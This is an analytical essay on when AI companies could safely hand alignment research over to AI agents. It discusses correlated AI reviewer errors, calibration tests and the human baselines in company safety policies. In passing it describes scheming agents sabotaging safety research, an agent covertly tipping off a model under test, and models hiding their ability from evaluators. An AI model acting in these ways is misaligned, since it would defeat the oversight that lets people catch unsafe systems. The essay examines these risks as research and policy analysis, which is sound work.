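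He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. A company can build an AI that does physics without making much progress in physics itself, and he thinks the same may be true of conceptual alignment research. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal for a slower transition to superintelligence, one of the plan's authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Greenblatt's rushed company would have months to work on this problem. The plan allows much more time because it relies on a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until around 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

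### Which top experts

Carlsmith raises a problem for his own standard when he asks who decides what counts as top-level alignment research. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the effective altruism movement had argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and still couldn't tell who was right. If the best people in a field reach opposite conclusions, an AI could match one of them perfectly and still be badly wrong.

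Greenblatt mostly doesn't accept this as an objection to deference. He names four people who disagree a huge amount but whose quality of reasoning would probably be good enough: Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Soares. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, and Soares wants the world to stop building them. Greenblatt concedes that errors on difficult questions might make the whole effort five times slower. But he doesn't think differences within the range these four people span would greatly increase the risk, provided the AIs have a moderate amount of time.

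Greenblatt expects experiments to clear up many of the disputes, and AI labour to be plentiful enough to pursue several strategies at once. A company could also combine several styles of reasoning in its AIs, and test each by checking what it would have predicted about events with known outcomes. Greenblatt adds that human researchers would have the same disagreements. The objection therefore gives a company no reason to prefer them to the AI, although it may be a reason to think both are dangerous.

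His reply works well for disagreements about research, because a company can try two methods of detecting deception and keep the better one. It works less well for decisions that can't be split, such as whether to train a more capable successor. Suppose the company consults five expert-level AIs, each with a different style of reasoning. Four put the chance of disaster at 5% and the fifth at 60%. The average is 16%, but the company still has to decide whether 16% is acceptable and whether the fifth AI has noticed something the others missed. Human experts seldom settle such questions by averaging their colleagues' opinions, so an AI that faithfully copied them might not do so either.

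The company's leaders also have to be willing to listen. Greenblatt expects that an honest, well-informed AI would tell a reckless company it was being reckless, which gives the company a motive to train the honesty away. Leaders might also overrule the AI's advice to slow down. He imagines some who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

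### What level is enough

Greenblatt writes that "we don't really know" what level would suffice. He calls the level of top experts a reasonable target but doubts that a company in a hurry could be confident of hitting any particular target. Such a company would have to judge whether deferring now was better than its alternatives. It might reasonably defer to an AI that fell short of top experts if it was about to lose its lead to a much more reckless rival. If it could safely stop for two years, it might keep even an expert-level AI under supervision. The expert standard therefore can't determine by itself when to defer, because that also depends on how much time the company has.

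Testing can narrow the uncertainty. Greenblatt suggests asking an AI to reproduce conceptual research that safety organisations have never published, so that it can't have learned the answers in training. A company could also run a long trial before the handoff. If the AIs were going to work for five months after the handoff, a one-month trial at fifty times human speed would cover about four years of human work. But if much of that work was conceptual, people might need many months, or even years, to check it. Even if the company had time to run the trial, its lead could run out before the checking was finished.

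### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, people would hand over research once agents outperform them at all relevant tasks. Clymer also wants agents to be better than people on every dimension relevant to the work. Greenblatt, by contrast, doesn't require an AI to be superhuman at every skill it will use after people defer to it, because he says it can "compensate for weaknesses with its strengths". Whether it can depends on how the parts of the work fit together.

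Suppose a project has three stages: designing an experiment, running it and working out what the result means. The project fails if any stage fails. An expert has a 0.75 chance of success at each stage, while an AI has chances of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The expert is more likely to finish the project, because the chance of finishing is the product of the three chances, which is 0.42 for the expert and 0.36 for the AI. But a company that chose by average score would choose the AI, which averages 0.77 to the expert's 0.75.

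If the AI gets two independent tries at the third stage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.58. It would be fair to give the expert a second try as well, but a second try at any one stage raises the expert's chance of finishing to only 0.53. The AI gains more because its weakness is concentrated in one stage.

| Who does the work | Chance of finishing |
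|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.36 |
| Expert alone | 0.42 |
| Expert, with a second try at one stage | 0.53 |
| AI, with a second try at stage 3 | 0.58 |
| AI at stages 1 and 2, expert at stage 3 | 0.68 |

A second try helps only if somebody recognises that the first one failed. If nobody can tell a wrong interpretation from a right one, the company has two answers and no way to choose between them, and the AI's chance of finishing stays at 0.36. A reviewer who approves every correct interpretation needs to catch only just over 28% of the wrong ones to bring the AI level with an expert who has one try. But if the second try comes from a copy of the AI with the same blind spot, it will be wrong too, and even a perfect reviewer can only reject both answers.

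The best option in the table is to let the AI do the first two stages and the expert do the third. Greenblatt accepts this kind of partial deference as a temporary arrangement. But any stage left to people limits how much faster the whole project can go. As the AI gets faster, the expert's stage becomes the main source of delay, so a company in a race will be most tempted to remove people from the stage where the AI is weakest.

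Greenblatt's standard is strict about judgement and fairly lenient about other abilities. He thinks an AI needs wisdom, conceptual ability and a sense of large-scale strategy for deference to go well, but it may be able to make up for slow learning with more data. A company can't safely leave the AI to acquire these three abilities after the handoff, because deciding how to improve them without adding to the risk may take the ones it lacks. He wants people to make those decisions until AIs are better at making them.

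Requiring the AI to match the best human on every task would be stricter, and it would undermine Greenblatt's reason for deferring early. AI abilities are uneven, so if a company relied on general progress to bring the AI's worst skill up to the level of the best human, the AI's other skills might by then be far beyond human. The company would then have to trust an AI it could hardly check. Greenblatt would rather train the weak skills directly, for example by having the AI practise forecasting, which is hard but easy to score once the events happen. He doubts that companies will do enough of this by default, since they have little immediate commercial reason to improve an AI's judgement on questions where feedback is poor.

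## The case that matching human skill is the wrong test

An AI could match the best experts at every part of alignment research and still lead a company to release a dangerous successor. Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made this argument in May 2026 against the plan to hand over research once agents outperform people at all relevant alignment tasks. They assume the agents are not scheming but make mistakes that nobody notices.

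The plan could also fail because scheming agents sabotage the research, or because agents and people together find no way to align the next system. But a company that finds no solution knows it has failed and can stop, while one with a convincing but wrong solution will go ahead.

### The overall safety assessment

Under the plan, each generation of AI helps to judge the next. Agent N and the human researchers study Agent N+1, and everything they learn goes into an overall estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. This safety assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

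To justify deployment, an assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, which means that events given a certain probability happen about that often. If a company makes a hundred calibrated assessments that each put the risk of scheming at 1%, about one of the hundred systems will be scheming. A research staff can be excellent at writing code and running experiments but badly calibrated about what its results show.

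An assessment depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred about the real system from a result on the stand-in. Other such tasks are combining many pieces of evidence and deciding which lines of research to pursue. Greenblatt's standard includes judgement, but an AI that judges exactly as well as the experts will share any mistake that all the experts make.

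These tasks can go wrong in two ways. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong. For example, a model might be judged honest when it behaved well because it had recognised the test. In an aggregation-level failure, each paper is as reliable as stated, but the assessment combines them badly, usually by treating them as more independent than they are. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once. A company could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

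Most sciences survive bad judgement because somebody eventually builds on a false result and finds that it doesn't hold. This works well in physics and less well in psychology. In alignment, researchers may not discover the mistake until they release a misaligned AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the problem as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Capability researchers rarely face this trade-off, because they can train a model, measure its score and try again.

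### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human alignment research contains hidden errors too, so the case against the plan depends on AI errors being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this:

1. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that judges miss.
2. Some mistakes will be alien, unlike any that people make. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, for example, so an agent could tip off the model it is testing in ways that a reviewer wouldn't think to check.
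3. Agents with shared weights and training tend to be wrong together.
4. Agents produce so much research that an assessment may rest on a huge number of papers, with more hidden connections than anyone could trace. Reviewers who are rushing to keep up will also catch less.
5. An alignment method for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

These reasons differ in strength. The first is a difference of degree, because human researchers also write for their colleagues' approval. A company can reduce the fourth problem by running fewer agents, and the fifth may not arise until AI is well beyond human ability. The second and third already apply, and researchers can measure how often reviewers make the same mistakes.

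The problem grows when agents invent the measures as well as improve the scores. In trials of automated alignment researchers so far, people have chosen the measures. Once agents choose them, a flaw in one measure will pass into every later study that uses it.

### Three reviewers and any number of copies

If three people check every paper for serious flaws, and each independently misses 20% of them, all three will miss the same flaw 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). An AI reviewer that misses only 10% is better than any one of them. But if all its copies miss the same flaws, a thousand copies will still miss 10%. Out of 1,000 flawed papers, the three people would let 8 through and the AI would let 100 through.

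A laboratory that compared the AI with its reviewers one at a time would replace all three, and more than twelve times as many flaws would get past it. It would do much better to keep the people and add the AI as a fourth reviewer. If the AI's misses are unrelated to theirs, only about one flawed paper in 1,000 would then get through. (More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each person wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, the three between them object to 27%, and someone has to sort those out.)

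Human reviewers are not independent either, since they tend to read the same papers and learn the same methods. The next table assumes that some flaws are invisible to all three reviewers and that their misses among the other flaws are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20% of all flaws. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses don't help predict another's, and 1 means that both miss exactly the same flaws.

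| Flaws invisible to all three people | Correlation between two people's misses | Flaws that all three miss | Flaws that every copy of the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.21 | 5.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 10.1% | 10% |

If 5% of flaws are invisible to everyone, the people miss 54 flaws instead of 8, while the AI misses 100. If 10% are invisible, the people no longer have an advantage.

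Forecasting provides some evidence of how correlated real people's errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors, and 0.77 as the average between three AI models. If reviewers were like forecasters, all three people in the example would miss about 3% to 7% of flaws. That is several times worse than 0.8% but still better than the AI. This is only a rough guide, though, because missing a flaw in a paper is a different kind of error from a bad forecast.

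Even a correlation of zero wouldn't guarantee the 0.8%. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. If three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and each pair jointly misses 4%, as it would if the reviewers were independent, all three could still miss anywhere from 0 to 4% together. A laboratory therefore has to test the whole team to find out what it misses.

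### High scores on easy questions

The example assumes that copies of an AI share all their mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Humanity's First Exam*, although they set out to study reliability. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right without tools. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

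Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated a single-try score and a stricter one, which is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%, so it trailed Astra by less than 7 points on the first measure and by 29 on the second.

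A company looking only at single-try scores could also conclude that the best models beat people. One person working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hard. But Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how well people would do on the stricter measure. Someone with a fixed 9.2% chance of getting each answer wrong would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes would tend to fall on the same questions. The test shows that a high score can hide unreliability, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable.

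It also gives some support to the assumption about copies. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong 2.2% of the time on one try and 2.1% of the time on all four of four tries, so checking its answer against three more of its own answers would have revealed almost none of its mistakes. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was wrong 31% of the time on one try but only 16% of the time on all four, so its copies would correct one another much more often.

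Models from different companies often failed on the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. People shared mistakes too. Three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. But people and models tended to struggle with different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were poor at counting objects, which people found easy. This fits the prediction that AI will make mistakes unlike human ones, and it is a good reason to have people and AI check each other.

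The test provides little direct evidence about research. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for alignment than misreading an experiment. The researchers also chose the questions to expose models' weaknesses, so the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks.

### Mixing models

If copies share blind spots, a company could use different models to check one another. How much this helps depends on how often each model errs as well as on how similar their errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

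both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' rates of missing errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities and found that errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. If misses had these correlations and each checker missed 10% of flaws, two copies of a model would both miss 9.2% of flaws, two different models 6.3%, and two independent checkers 1%. Using different models is better than using copies, but it loses most of the benefit of an independent second checker.

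The gain can be smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to label claims as true or false based on the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. Adding a less similar model doesn't help if that model makes more mistakes.

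Larger groups have the same problem. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, so no vote among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their judgments carried about as much information as those of 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

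Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because Kohli treats the majority answer of a hundred people as correct, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On one multiple-choice test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

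A person may be a better partner for an AI than another AI. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect fake images in legal evidence. The models' results correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. By the formula above, a pair of AIs that each miss 10% of flaws would let 7–9% through. Replacing one AI with a person who misses 20% would lower that to 5–6%. If the same pattern holds in research review, a company that removes its last human checkers loses more than the checkers' individual scores suggest.

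### Discounting the evidence, or refusing the handoff

A company that knows AI papers often contain hidden mistakes could also protect itself by giving each paper less weight. It would lose some of the benefit of automation, but it might avoid overconfidence. This works if the mistakes are unrelated, but not if many papers share the same one. Even if each paper raises the odds that a system is safe by only 10%, a hundred papers that the company treats as independent raise the odds almost 14,000-fold. The company would have to discount the research as a whole, which requires estimating how likely it is that all the papers share a false assumption, and that is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

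Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee good checks either. Human researchers wrongly believed in the aether for decades, and a human-written safety assessment can rest on a shared assumption as easily as an AI-written one. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they have not measured how much worse AI research would be. If the difference is small, the speed of AI could outweigh it.

Refusing a handoff is also risky, because safety work left to people may fall behind automated work on capabilities. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says safety work has to either outpace capability work or hold it back. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger if the company also slows its capability work.

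Other sciences will have to judge AI research too, and their methods might carry over to alignment. Carlsmith points out that mistakes in those fields may do less harm than in alignment. But he worries that automation will reach other sciences too late for alignment researchers to learn from them.

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents that reliably do the hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research, and they discuss two approaches. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has without some way to judge the harder task. Or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Existing methods, such as debate between AIs, lack a good way to combine the smaller judgements when their evidence overlaps.

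### Testing for hidden errors instead of skill

If hidden errors are the main danger, a company should test whether its research process accurately estimates how reliable its conclusions are and catches its own mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents' predictions on sets of related events. For example, an agent might correctly give each of ten experimental results a 90% chance of holding up. The chance that all ten hold up is 35% if they are independent, but 90% if they all depend on one assumption. An agent that had only practised forecasting events one at a time could get every individual probability right and still be badly wrong about the set.

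An assessor must be well calibrated and also able to tell faulty models from sound ones. If a fifth of the models in a test have a hidden fault, an assessor who puts the risk at 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in identifying the faulty ones. Calibration is also very hard to measure for small risks. A company would need about 300 deployments without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk of each was below 1%, and it will have only a few generations of AI to learn from. It must therefore test calibration on other questions and judge how far the results carry over.

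To measure error detection, researchers can plant flaws and count how many go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them, because people who miss simple flaws will probably miss subtle ones too. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands, but that a similar one might. In either test, evaluators should record who missed each flaw. In the earlier example, this record would show that 8 flawed papers got past the whole team, which can't be calculated from the individual miss rates of 20% and 10%.

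Some mistakes are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove at least 11% false without an answer key. It can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently, the kind most likely to survive in a polished safety assessment.

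These tests still need a human baseline. If an AI research process misses 5% of planted flaws, that might be a reason for a handoff if the laboratory's present staff miss 8%, but a reason against one if they miss 1%. The fair comparison is with the whole team, working with its usual reviews, time and tools. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a project that people have already finished, and comparing the agents' continuation of it with what people did.

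A human comparison could also test their central claim. The same reviewers would look for flaws in research by people and by AI, without knowing which was which. If they caught 90% of the flaws in the human work but only 70% of equally serious ones in the AI work, then AI errors would be harder to find, however skilled the AI was.

Beating the human team shows only that the AI is the safer of the two options. If the staff would miss 8% of the flaws that could cause a catastrophe and the AI would miss 5%, the company should prefer the AI's assessment, but it still has good reason not to deploy the system being assessed.

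## How company safety policies use human baselines

AI companies already compare their models with human researchers in their published safety policies, mostly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and seldom to decide when it may take over research. A human baseline can serve as an alarm threshold, the capability level at which stronger safeguards are required. It can also serve as a permission threshold, the level an AI must reach before people give it more responsibility, or as a ceiling, the level beyond which developers may not take an AI, at least until they meet some further condition.

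In the earlier example of three researchers, the AI scored 70 on every task, which was above the median score and below the best one. How a company should respond depends on which baseline it chooses and what it uses that baseline for.

| Use of the baseline | Set at the median researcher | Set at the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | The company must strengthen its safeguards now | No new safeguards are due yet |
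| Permission threshold | The AI may take on more responsibility | The AI stays under supervision |
| Ceiling | The AI is already over the limit | The company may go on making it more capable |

A model reaches a low human baseline early, so the baseline is cautious when used to trigger a warning but permissive when used to decide whether to hand research to AI systems. If a company defined "human-level researcher" as a competent new recruit and used that definition for both purposes, it would get an early warning but would also hand over research recklessly.

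Overrating a model is also the safer mistake for an alarm, while underrating it is safer for a permission threshold. An alarm that goes off too soon wastes some money on safeguards, but permission granted too soon lets the model take over work it can't do. Testers deciding whether to set off an alarm should therefore give the model good tools and several tries, and worry that it is hiding its ability. Testers deciding whether to grant permission should look at how often it fails. On a test such as *Humanity's First Exam*, the single-try score is the better guide for an alarm, and the stricter score for being right every time is the better guide for a permission.

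### From one new recruit to the whole staff

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one of its thresholds at the ability to do all the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to secure it well enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it. The company would also have to write a case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

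The ability to automate a new recruit's work is a sensible warning threshold. One new recruit is not dangerous, but a company that can automate one can run thousands of copies, and will probably be able to automate more senior people before long. The same threshold would be absurd for permitting AI to make decisions, since no laboratory lets its newest recruit decide whether a system is safe to release. Version 2.2 also had a higher threshold, for AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. At that level, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft by states.

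The company has since replaced both thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a single threshold for automated research and development, which a company can meet by passing either of two tests. A company passes the replacement test if the models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It passes the doubling test if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that probably include automation.

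The replacement test uses a whole-team baseline, so Anthropic's threshold now refers to its entire staff instead of its most junior staff. Taken alone, the new threshold would be reached much later than the old one. A model that could do every job except one would not meet it, however much work it did. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't added one for research ability.

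The cost condition makes the alarm more sensitive than it would be if the AI had to be as cheap as people. Suppose the research staff cost $2 billion a year. An AI that could replace them for $9 billion would meet the test, even though the company would have no financial reason to make the switch. An AI that could replace them for $11 billion would fail the test, although it might be just as dangerous. A permission threshold would not need this condition, because an AI's price does not affect whether its safety research is correct.

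### Double the rate of progress

The baseline in the doubling test is the whole team's speed when people did nearly all of the company's work, not an individual researcher's performance. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

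Anthropic defines "double" the normal rate of progress as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, a company normally triples its computing power in a year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective scaleup". At double the rate, the company would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold gain, which is twice the normal ninefold, would be only about 1.3 years' worth of normal progress.

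Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less than this, because researchers improve algorithms but don't build the extra data centres. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, multiplying labour alone by some number multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by only the square root of that number. To make algorithms improve three times as fast, AI would have to make researchers' labour nine times as productive.

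| Yearly gain, with computing power tripling | Algorithms | Total | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Researchers nine times as productive | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On these assumptions, doubling everyone's productivity speeds up progress by only about a fifth. Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take a labour gain of four to nine times. She gives a range because nobody knows exactly how much of the speedup comes from AI. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

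The doubling test therefore gives a late warning about how much of the research AI is doing, because AI may already have multiplied the staff's effective labour several times over by the time the threshold is met. The test is better suited to detecting an explosive feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect this loop.

The July revision made that purpose clearer. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed, and AI doubles it back to the old speed. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the company would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. But it could matter a great deal to a decision about handing research to AI, since people would be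 depending on AI for half of what they achieved.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

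The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It has another for AI that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

| Policy | Human comparison | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | Expert, at the lowest grade |
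| Anthropic, 2026 | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Whole team |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's progress without much AI help, doubled | Whole team, by speed |
| OpenAI, "High" | A strong mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Expert |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Best human, or whole team by speed |
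| Google DeepMind | Any team improving AI at Google, at comparable cost | Whole team |

All of these comparisons could describe "human-level" AI research, but a model might reach one years before another. To meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, a model must be a good assistant to people who stay in their jobs, while the Anthropic and Google DeepMind tests require it to do the work without them. Google DeepMind's test is less demanding than Anthropic's in that the AI has to replace only a single team rather than a whole research staff, but more demanding in that the AI must not cost much more than the people it replaces.

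A high threshold can still be cautious if crossing it has strong consequences. OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold at a fivefold speedup, far above Anthropic's doubling, but its framework calls for the company to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's thresholds mainly call for tighter security and a review of the risks.

### Basic training and world-leading specialists

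Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show why one policy may need both a low baseline and a high one. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage, compared with what those people could do without the model.

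The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To meet it, a model must enable a well-funded team, perhaps with recent PhDs from top universities, to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there are hundreds of these specialists.

A model that can help a biology graduate may be far from able to replace one of those specialists. With only the higher threshold, Anthropic would take no special precautions while its models helped large numbers of less skilled people make known weapons. With only the lower one, it would not be alerted when a model became dangerous in the hands of a well-funded team. Each threshold is set at about the right level for a particular kind of attacker, but neither would help decide whether an AI should run a biology laboratory.

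Anthropic also limits the team in the comparison to the best AI available in 2023. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise with every release. If each of five successive models made a team 30% more capable than the last one did, no single comparison would look alarming, but the fifth model would leave the team 3.7 times as capable as at the start. OpenAI avoids the same problem by comparing its researchers with themselves in 2024.

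In 2025 the higher threshold concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which already have expert teams. Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. This changed the human comparison, which a reader could miss if they saw only that a model was "below the higher threshold" in both years.

### An alarm that sounds before the event

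In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as they stood in mid-July. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company said it was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research but still considered the risk of the most serious harms low. In the public version, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which would not meet the doubling test.

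METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

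In Anthropic's example, a speedup of 1.97 instead of 2 would produce a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish the two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private report as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

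Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule for cases like this. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. This is a large change in the burden of proof, and perhaps a more important one than the move from an entry-level researcher to the whole staff. Under the old rule, METR's conclusion that a crossing was plausible would probably have been enough to bring in the safeguards. (METR had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning about an earlier model. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, the evaluators did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.)

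Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks, in documents for its planned sale of shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document stating that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen in its current models.

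The two statements are consistent, because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, had gone further on 6 November, concluding that the company had already crossed the threshold. She based this on METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Acting on a forecast is good practice when a threshold serves as an alarm, because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is over, and safeguards such as better security take months to build. Acting on a forecast would be a bad mistake when a threshold grants permission. A forecast that next year's model will be a reliable researcher is a reason to prepare for a handoff, but it doesn't justify letting this year's model do the work unsupervised.

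An expected crossing is also harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

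### What happens after the alarm

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. In version 3.4, the company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports with outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in a separate roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals, not hard commitments.

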